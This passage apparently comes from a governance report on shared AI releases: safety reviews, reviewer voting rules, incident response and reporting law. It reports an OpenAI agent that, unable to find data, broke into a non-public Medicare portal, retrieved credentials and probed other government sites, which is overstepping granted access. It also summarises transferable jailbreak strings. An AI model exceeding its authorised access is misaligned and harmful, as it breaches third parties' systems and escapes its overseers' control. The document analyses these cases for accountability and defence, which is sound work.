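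Kokotajlo's complaint about what happened next is compatible with Shaw's reply. The board may have learned of the test, reviewed the model late and approved it, which Kokotajlo could fairly describe as doing nothing to stop the rollout. But a late review is weaker than an early one, even when the reviewers are honest. By then Microsoft had a nearly finished product and was planning its launch, so a refusal would have been far more disruptive than a few months earlier.

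### Testimony and verdict in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning their charitable purpose. At the May 2026 trial in Oakland, California, his lawyers cited skipped safety reviews as evidence of how OpenAI was run.

Campbell told the court that the model tested in India did not present a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent. She said that the company needed processes "we know are being followed reliably" as the technology grew more powerful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert witness, said that a board could not accept an unreviewed release even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts they alleged, and he had earned at least $300,000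 from the case by the time he testified.

A good argument for this view is that if people can skip a review when they feel sure of the model, they may skip it when they are wrongly sure, which is the mistake the review is meant to catch. But Campbell's concession also matters, because nobody at the trial is reported to have shown that the missing review caused an injury. So although the Indian test is strong evidence that the board lacked authority, it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was dangerous.

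Schizer was discussing a separate episode, in which Altman allegedly released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). A report on SarkariForms also places the GPT-4 Turbo launch in India. It has probably confused the two events, because OpenAI did not announce that model until November 2023, about a year after the Bing test.

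The two episodes would be different kinds of failure. In India, a partner with its own access to the model deployed it without waiting for the reviewers. With GPT-4 Turbo, if Murati is right, a senior executive told a colleague that no review was necessary. Anyone who can decide which models need a review can avoid one without overruling the reviewers. The medicines partners would therefore have to decide who judges whether a new version is different enough to go back to the university for review. The company that compresses the model, for example, may see that as routine engineering.

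OpenAI and its chief executive rejected the broader accusations. Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. When the Indian test was first reported in 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was proud of its safety record and gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

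The verdict did not settle any of this. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that it did not rule on their merits. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, because the claims were too late. The claims also concerned a charity's money and purpose, so even a ruling on the merits might not have settled who should have approved the Indian test.

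McCauley's testimony concerned the board's authority. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they relied on him for information, and McCauley said they did not trust what they heard enough to make informed decisions. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly because of the Indian test, according to TechCrunch. Staff sided with him, Microsoft worked to restore him, and within days he was back and his opponents on the board were leaving. The directors could not enforce their decision because the company depended on people who refused to accept it.

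### How BigScience made decisions

Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal board that one of them could bypass, but the BigScience volunteers who built BLOOM had no legal entity that could hold a final power of approval. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and organised themselves into 30 working groups on matters such as data, model design, evaluation and law. People could join more than one group. Project records show contributions from 365 people, at most about 30% of those who registered.

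The groups decided by consensus, which in most volunteer projects means a proposal passes when no one still objects. This gives every participant something close to a veto, but only while they are paying attention. A volunteer who misses a call or a week of messages counts as agreeing. People who can attend every meeting therefore have more influence, and they tend to be those whose employers pay them to be there.

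Deciding by consensus also doesn't work when a deadline arrives before people agree. BLOOM trained for about three and a half months on 384 processors of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, using time that a public grant had paid for. If the processors stood idle while volunteers discussed the model's design, the project lost that time. Someone had to decide when to end the discussion, and when a deadline required a decision, the company Hugging Face made it. Hugging Face had started the project with French researchers, and unlike BigScience, it had paid staff and could sign contracts.

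This was a practical solution, and without it BLOOM might not have appeared. But it also gave authority to the organisation with the most staff and resources, without any formal decision to put it in charge. If Hugging Face had overruled a working group's safety concern to meet a deadline, the volunteers could have protested or left, but there was no members' meeting with the legal power to overrule the company. A RACI table would have shown many tasks with a large group responsible and nobody accountable until the deadline came.

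Only 24 people, about 2% of those who registered, answered a survey of the project's participants. Those who answered may well have been more involved than the rest, or more annoyed. Their answers are useful accounts of how the work felt to them, but they can't establish how most volunteers regarded Hugging Face's role, or whether anyone held back an objection because the schedule was tight.

BigScience relied partly on its licence to prevent harm. Anyone may download BLOOM, but the licence forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice, so the medicines partners would have broken it if they had built their app on BLOOM. Such a licence restricts what users do after a release, so it doesn't help a volunteer who thinks the model shouldn't come out yet. For the licence to be enforced, someone also has to notice violations and be willing to go to court over them.

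### Open model projects since BLOOM

Later projects have mostly had an organisation behind them from the start. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow jointly ran BigScience's successor, BigCode, which builds models for programming. BigCode published a governance card, which describes how the project was organised and run. Outsiders can compare the project's actions with the card, even if they can't change those actions.

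Johan Linåker, Cailean Osborne and colleagues studied a wider range of projects in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). They interviewed the developers of 14 open language models in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, and found five ways of organising a project, ranging from a single company to a grassroots community sponsored by a nonprofit. The projects differed in how far they centralised control and how they involved outsiders, who helped with datasets, benchmarks and software as well as the models.

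A project can accept contributions from outsiders without letting them make decisions. A company that publishes its weights and accepts hundreds of outside improvements may still let one manager decide on every release, as NVIDIA has reserved the right to do in its coalition. A grassroots project with a sponsor spreads decisions more widely, and the sponsor provides the legal entity that BigScience lacked. But the sponsor may then gain the kind of influence that Hugging Face had.

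Linåker and colleagues conducted 14 interviews to describe collaboration, and didn't measure whether one arrangement stops more unsafe models than another. It is also often hard to tell from public documents who has the final say. Even the Apertus project, whose review can block a candidate, hasn't publicly named who makes the final decision. To find out who has authority in an open project, a reader could ask who controls the account that uploads the weights. That person or organisation can always refuse to publish, and may be the only one able to block a release if the project has no binding agreement.

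This control lasts only until the upload. After that, anyone who modifies the model makes their own release decision, and users may never use the version the original developer approved. If a developer approves a model on the understanding that others will add safeguards, as OpenEuroLLM did, each party adapting the model needs someone who can refuse to release the adapted version.

### How many reviewers should be able to block

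Suppose the medicines partners appoint three reviewers, who work independently and each see everything. If the model has a serious flaw, each reviewer has a 0.7 chance of catching it. If the model is sound, each has a 0.1 chance of objecting by mistake. These invented numbers make it possible to compare rules for combining the reviewers' opinions.

If any one of the three reviewers can veto the release, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. A sound release goes through only when none of the three objects, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule blocks 27.1% of sound releases.

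Under majority rule, at least two of the three reviewers must object to block a release. A flawed model is released if no reviewer catches the flaw (0.3³ = 0.027) or only one does (3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189), a total probability of 21.6%. A sound model is blocked if exactly two reviewers object (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.001), a total probability of 2.8%.

| Who must object to block a release | Flawed releases missed | Sound releases blocked |
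|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

Consensus could mean either the second row of the table or the last. If the partners need consensus to release, any one reviewer can block. But if they need consensus to stop a scheduled release, all three reviewers have to object, and they miss about two-thirds of serious flaws. A project can move from the first arrangement to the second without changing its written rules, for instance when a company announces a launch date before the review has finished.

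No rule in the table is best for every project. If 10 of 100 proposed releases have a serious flaw, giving each reviewer a veto stops about 1.9 more flawed releases than majority rule does, but wrongly blocks about 22 more sound ones. The veto is worth having if letting a flaw through is more than about 12 times as bad as blocking a sound release. That may well be true of a medicines app, where a wrongful block usually means a few weeks' delay but a missed flaw could kill someone. If half of proposed releases were flawed, the veto would be better once a missed flaw was 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful block.

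These figures depend heavily on the reviewers judging independently. If all three read the same test report and reach the same conclusion from it, they act as one reviewer. The second and third signatures then create a false sense of security, because the partners still miss 30% of flaws and block 10% of sound releases under every rule in the table.

Partial dependence does nearly as much damage. Suppose the report contains evidence of a flaw 80% of the time, and each reviewer, reading it separately, notices that evidence with probability 0.875. Each reviewer still catches 70% of flaws (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7), so their individual records look the same as before, but nobody can catch a flaw that the report leaves out. If each reviewer has a veto, about 20% of flaws get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), more than seven times the figure for independent reviewers. Majority rule would miss about 23%,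 so the choice of voting rule now hardly matters. The partners would gain more from commissioning a second report than from adding a fourth reviewer.

Institutions that share a project can easily approve a model that none of them has examined. For example, a university might write the only evaluation, the deploying company's safety officer might read its summary, and a board member might read the safety officer's slides. If the university evaluated the model before it was compressed, all three would be approving the compressed version without having examined it.

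Majority rule also makes little sense when the reviewers have different expertise. If a pharmacist checks drug interactions while two other reviewers check data security and the Finnish translation, the pharmacist may be the only one able to recognise a missing warning. The other two could outvote her without evidence that she is wrong. Specialists therefore need a veto within their own field, while majority rule suits reviewers who have all examined the same thing.

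Vetoes have disadvantages that the calculation leaves out. A partner might use one to demand a larger share of the revenue, so the agreement should limit vetoes to stated safety grounds and require written reasons. Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that two others can catch what they miss, as in the volunteer's dilemma. And a developer might keep resubmitting a flawed model until it passed. If three new reviewers examined the same model each time, it would have about a 24% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, compared with 2.7% in a single attempt. Reviewers can prevent this by keeping a record of past objections and asking what has changed.

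### When majorities accept every condition but oppose the release

So far each reviewer has given a single verdict, but release boards often vote on separate conditions so that the developer knows what to fix. The earlier example from List and Pettit's work on group agency showed that two conditions can each win a majority while most of the board opposes the release, a problem called the discursive dilemma. With three conditions, the board may even approve a release that every member opposes.

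| Condition | University | Training company | Deploying company | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings reach the patient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients' data are secure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff are ready to handle incidents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three hold, so release | No | No | No | No |

Each of the three partners thinks a different condition for release has failed. If the chair holds a vote on each condition, every condition passes two to one and the model is released, but if the chair asks only whether to release the model, all three vote no. This can happen even when everyone reasons well and votes honestly. A chair who knows the partners' views in advance can get either result by choosing which question to put to the vote.

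Voting on each condition for release helps accountability because the board can give reasons that follow from its recorded judgements. If the board votes only on whether to approve the release, it may refuse without a majority agreeing on any particular objection. The developer then doesn't know what it would have to change to get approval.

Condition-by-condition voting also tempts members to misreport their views. In the earlier two-condition case, the training company believed the model was accurate enough but doubted the safeguards, while the deploying company doubted the accuracy. The training company could have blocked the release by voting no on accuracy as well, creating a majority against that condition. The board would have reached the result most members wanted, but its record would have been false, and engineers might have spent weeks improving accuracy that two of the three partners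 thought was good enough.

Better procedures can't remove the problem altogether. It is reasonable to want a voting rule that accepts any consistent combination of views from the members, counts all members equally and treats every question alike. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that when the questions are logically connected in this way, any rule that does all three will sometimes leave the group with contradictory or incomplete judgements.

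A release board can give up one of these demands without much loss. It could stop counting members equally and let the partner with the relevant expertise decide each condition. In the table, if the university has the pharmacists, it could block the release by rejecting the warnings, whatever the companies think. The board could also require more than a bare majority. If each of the three conditions needs five-sixths support, no more than a sixth of the members can reject any one condition, so no more than half can reject at least one, and at least half must favour the release. On a board of three, this rule requires unanimity on every condition, which gives each member a veto.

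Another option is to hold both votes and release the model only if it passes each condition and a majority then supports the release. If the conditions pass but the final vote fails, the members who voted no must name the condition they think has failed. In the example, the developer would receive three specific objections, each from a partner that can say what evidence would satisfy it.

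## Who handles an incident that crosses institutions

A release can injure someone even if every partner approved it. The partners then have to act together, because each holds only some of the records and controls.

### Incidents, flaws and near misses

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident, roughly, as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. In the medicines project, the length cap that cuts off warnings is a flaw from the day the deploying company sets it. If a patient on warfarin reads a shortened answer but a pharmacist talks her out of buying ibuprofen, that is a near miss, and if she takes the ibuprofen and bleeds, it is an incident.

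Flaws, incidents and near misses need to be reported differently. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells only the people who can fix it, because publicity could help an attacker. After an incident, the people affected need to know quickly, even if nobody can fix anything yet. Near misses are the most likely to go unreported, since a patient who came to no harm rarely complains.

### From detection to correction

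Someone first has to notice the harm (detection) and stop it from getting worse (containment). The partners then have to tell those who need to know (notification), find the cause (investigation) and remove it (correction). In the medicines project, the evidence and the controls would be spread out as follows.

| Stage | Who holds the evidence | Who can act | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Deploying company: complaints and app logs | Whoever reads the complaint | A named contact at each partner |
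| Containment | Deploying company: settings; training company: list of customers with the same model | Deploying company can take the app offline; training company can withdraw the model | Patients using the app |
| Notification | Whoever first links the harm to the app | The partner with the duty to report | Injured patients, regulators, other customers |
| Investigation | All four: app logs, model versions, computing records, test results | Each partner can preserve and share its own records | The other partners and any regulator involved |
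| Correction | Training company and university | Training company can change the weights; deploying company can change the app | Patients, and the university so that it can retest |

The stages overlap. The deploying company can lift the cap before anyone knows exactly why the warning disappeared, and it can alert patients while engineers are still investigating. Containment can also damage the investigation. If an engineer swaps in an older model and the app deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody may be able to reproduce the answer the patient saw. So on the first day, somebody has to ask every partner to preserve its records, including partners who doubt they were involved.

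Hopkins and colleagues distinguish recourse (halting a harm), repair (correcting it), reparation (compensating for it), and prevention (reducing it before it occurs). Each may have to come from a different institution. The deploying company can halt the harm by lifting the cap, but only the training company can retrain the model to put warnings first, and neither step compensates the patient for the hospital bill. Hopkins and colleagues add that AI supply chains lack the redundancy and conventional practices that make failures easy to isolate and correct.

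### The blacklisted address in Switzerland

While collecting images for version 1.5, the Apertus team had to download them from a very large number of sites, because many image datasets are lists of web addresses. The team did this from Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. A small fraction of the sites were on security blacklists, and the requests repeatedly set off CSCS's security monitoring. The software also retried requests that were refused, and internet service providers eventually blacklisted the address that Alps used for outgoing traffic.

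Every project on Alps shares that connection, so the blacklisting could have disrupted scientific work unrelated to Apertus. Xu and colleagues don't report that it did. If no other project lost access, this was an incident for Apertus and a near miss for the other projects. Another passage in their report mentions only a risk of blocking. The fuller account is probably more reliable, because it includes who did the blacklisting and why the team stopped collecting data.

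The Apertus team could stop the downloads and CSCS could watch the traffic, but the service providers controlled their own blacklists. The team paused collection and built a filter with CSCS's network and security staff, after finding that one widely used list of bad sites wasn't enough. Before each run, the filter fetches several current lists of dangerous addresses, including some that CSCS's monitoring uses. All downloads go through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against the lists, including any redirects. In its first production run, the filter rejected fewer than one in 10,000 downloads, so the project lost almost no data.

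This incident was easier to handle than most because CSCS could see the suspicious traffic itself, had a direct interest in protecting its other users, and already worked with the people whose software was causing the trouble. None of this was true when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the model couldn't get the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice.

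The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used those documents. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports when Services Australia alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency.

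| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
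| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing old agent runs after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had records of the agent's actions, but apparently nobody had checked them for a breach. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after that.

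OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

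The first message was still inaccurate after a four-week wait. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI's later statement, as IT-Online reported it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters because a security team may leave passwords unchanged if it believes nobody has seen them. An earlier email might have contained the same mistake, but OpenAI would have had more time to correct it.

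OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It described the problem as a "security vulnerability" and emailed an address where members of the public report weaknesses. OpenAI's own agent had already broken in, run commands and written files on the server, so the agency needed to investigate as well as repair the weakness. A vulnerability report would have been reasonable for a flaw that nobody had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reported that staff checked the inbox only once a day. The email waited about 36 hours, and a weekend then passed before the agency started checking whether the weakness was real.

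The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. Nine days passed between the email and the prime minister's office hearing about it. Services Australia also had a record of slow reporting. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. These were different breaches, mostly involving customers whom criminals had tricked, but they suggest that an earlier email wouldn't have guaranteed a fast response.

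What senior people at OpenAI knew is less clear. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, but this doesn't show that Altman knew about it.

Ministers and OpenAI also described the agent's contact with other government websites differently. Ministers first called it "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency and had tried and failed to get around access controls at a national health institute. OpenAI could see the failed attempts in the agents' records, but ministers who relied on the affected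 websites may have had incomplete information.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal held statistics rather than patients' files, and OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025.

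### Withdrawing LAION-5B

OpenAI could stop its agent and Services Australia could close the hole in its server. A fault in a dataset is harder to contain once others have copied it. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of almost six billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography and other disturbing material in a smaller predecessor in 2021.

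In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel couldn't lawfully download the images, so he used services that compare images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

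| Institution | What it could withdraw | What stayed out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Its own list of links | Copies of the list and the images themselves |
| Websites hosting the images | The images | Copies that developers had downloaded |
| Developers who had used the list | Their own copies and models | Models that others had downloaded |
| Model-hosting sites | Files on their own servers | Copies elsewhere |

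LAION took the dataset offline the same week, and the researchers passed the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the images could be removed too. Eight months later, in August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, having removed 2,236 links with the help of lists from child protection bodies. Developers who still had the old version had to wait until then for an official cleaned version to compare it with, so that they could delete whatever LAION had removed. LAION could hardly have published a list of only the bad links, since that would have given people a directory of abuse images.

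Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without publicly explaining why, but others still had copies. Thiel also cautioned that removing every abuse image from the training data wouldn't necessarily make a model safe, because a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity separately may be able to combine the two.

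LAION also had no way to reach everyone who held a copy. The Apertus project reduces this problem with its download record, which lets it send updates to deployers. The updates still won't reach a firm that gets a copy from somebody else, and the project can't make anyone install them.

### When one flaw affects several developers

Models from several developers can also share a flaw without the developers knowing it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made openly available models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which came from three companies. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

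This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix a flaw and gives them time to do so before making it public. Software security has institutions for this, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to the affected companies and normally makes the flaw public after 45 days, whether or not they have a fix.

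Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI needs something similar. A researcher who finds a flaw may not know which developers share it or whom to contact at each, and could face a lawsuit or lose an account for breaking a company's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form that includes the system tested and how to reproduce the flaw. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers, and a coordination centre to send each report to everyone it may concern.

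Suppose the university finds that patients can get instructions for a fatal overdose by claiming to be nurses. The training company built its model on another developer's base model, which 40 other firms use. The university knows only its own partners, and the training company knows its supplier but not the supplier's other customers. A coordination centre could send the report to the supplier and ask it to alert those firms.

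A flaw is harder to keep secret when more developers know about it. If each firm had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 14% with three firms and 40% with ten. A fixed publication date limits how long the flaw has to stay secret, but it may leave customers exposed if their firm is slow to fix it. Private warnings are even harder for models with published weights, because the developer often doesn't know who is using them. The only way to warn all those users may be to warn the public, which would also alert attackers.

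AI flaws are also less clear-cut than most software bugs. A prompt may trigger a flaw once in 20 attempts, fail after a minor update and succeed again on a fine-tuned version. The standard form would help developers reproduce a result, but each would still have to test its own system. Longpre and colleagues' scheme is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how much it would speed up fixes.

Companies have adopted narrower arrangements. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This could spread a warning quickly among the largest developers, but it leaves out the universities and small firms that adapt those developers' models. In June 2025 OpenAI published a policy on reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software,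 which sets no fixed publication deadline by default. That flexibility suits a flaw nobody has exploited, but it works poorly for telling an organisation about a break-in that has already happened.

### How long developers have to report

Three sets of rules give some AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to companies that sign it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three concern the most advanced models or their developers, and each determines which party has to report.

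| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
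| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's announcement | State office in the Department of Financial Services |

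The Code sets the shortest deadlines for the most urgent harms, with more information due later. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but a developer that takes three weeks to determine whether an incident occurred might still meet New York's deadline.

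If OpenAI's reporting clock had started on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have run out on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Even the 72-hour deadline would have cut only 26 days from that delay, because reporting deadlines don't shorten the time before a company looks at its own records.

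SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make such a catastrophe more likely. All three sets of rules direct reports to public authorities in the EU or the two states, so a company could comply fully without notifying the foreign agency whose server its model had entered.

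Australia plans to close this gap. Firms there must already disclose an intrusion into their systems within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the duty falls on the organisation that was breached, and in the Medicare case that organisation didn't know about the intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about such breaches, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

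In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't notify the government quickly. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, although the reporting deadline is undecided. This protection matters because OpenAI might have been the only party able to discover the breach, and a company in that position has less reason to search its records if it will be punished for what it finds.

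### A missed deadline in the medicines project

Probably none of these three sets of rules would bind the medicines partners, whose model is small. But suppose they copy the Code's 15-day deadline for serious harm to health into their agreement without specifying when the 15 days start. On day 0, the patient on warfarin goes into hospital with a bleed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | Her daughter complains to the deploying company, which files the message under "incomplete answers" |
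| 9 | The company's pharmacist reads it, suspects the app and writes to the training company's support address |
| 12 | An engineer at the training company opens the message |
| 16 | The engineer asks the model the same question, sees the warning and replies that the model works |
| 23 | The deploying company's lawyers allow it to share the patient's full logs |
| 26 | The engineer compares the two answers and sees that the app cut off the warning |
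| 28 | The partners send their report |

No step takes longer than a week, and nobody hides anything. The engineer's honest reply on day 16 still delays the investigation, because the test didn't include the length cap. The deploying company can see the harm from the start, but the training company has the model that would help explain it, and neither can confirm the cause until they compare records.

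Whether the report is late depends on whose knowledge starts the clock.

| Clock starts when | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint arrives (day 4) | Day 7 | Day 19 |
| The pharmacist suspects the app (day 9) | Day 12 | Day 24 |
| The training company reads the message (day 12) | Day 15 | Day 27 |
| The training company confirms the cause (day 26) | Day 29 | Day 41 |

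A report on day 28 misses every deadline except those in the last row. The starting point affects the due date more than the length of the deadline does. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes the report due 12 days earlier, but counting from the complaint instead of the confirmation makes it due 22 days earlier.

The deploying company has enough for a first report on day 9. It knows what the patient asked, what appeared on her screen and that she was later admitted with a bleed. It can report the cause when the engineer finds it. It can also lift the length cap without waiting for the engineer. If it does so on day 9, other patients will see the full warning 17 days before anyone proves that its absence caused the harm.

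## Whom the law holds responsible

The medicines partners could decide among themselves which of them had to report the bleed. But when a statute creates a duty, it also determines who bears it, and partners who had planned for someone else to do the work may learn from a regulator that they are responsible.

Lawmakers can hold one party responsible for the whole product, whoever did the work. The deploying company would then be responsible for the medicines app even though another firm compressed the model. Or they can give each party duties that match what it controls, so the training company has to document the model and the deploying company has to check the app. The EU's AI Act does some of both. The laws of California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models are closer to the single-party approach because they place duties on the developer and few or none on its partners.

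### Roles under the EU AI Act

The Act separates models from the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and others can put it into their products. A system is the finished product, such as an app. The provider of either is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a pharmacy that consults the app at its counter.

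The strictest rules for systems apply to those that the Act classes as high-risk. Some fall into this class because of their use, for example in hiring or border control, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces with the Act's definitions, determines when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties. It does so if it:

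- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency would become a provider by the last route. It would then have to show that the system is safe for a purpose the chatbot's maker never tested, and it would lack the records needed to do so.

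The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies what the original provider must give the new one: sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker could put that restriction in its standard terms, and the hospital would then have to manage without the records or not use the chatbot.

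The amendment also strengthened Article 25's rule on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it must agree in writing on the information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. Makers of free open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text makes breaches of both rules punishable by fines. If the medicines app were a high-risk medical device, the deploying company would need such an agreement with the training company, and a promise to announce any compression of the model would belong in it.

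These duties don't apply yet because Article 25 is among the high-risk rules that the amendment postponed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

### Who is the provider of a shared model

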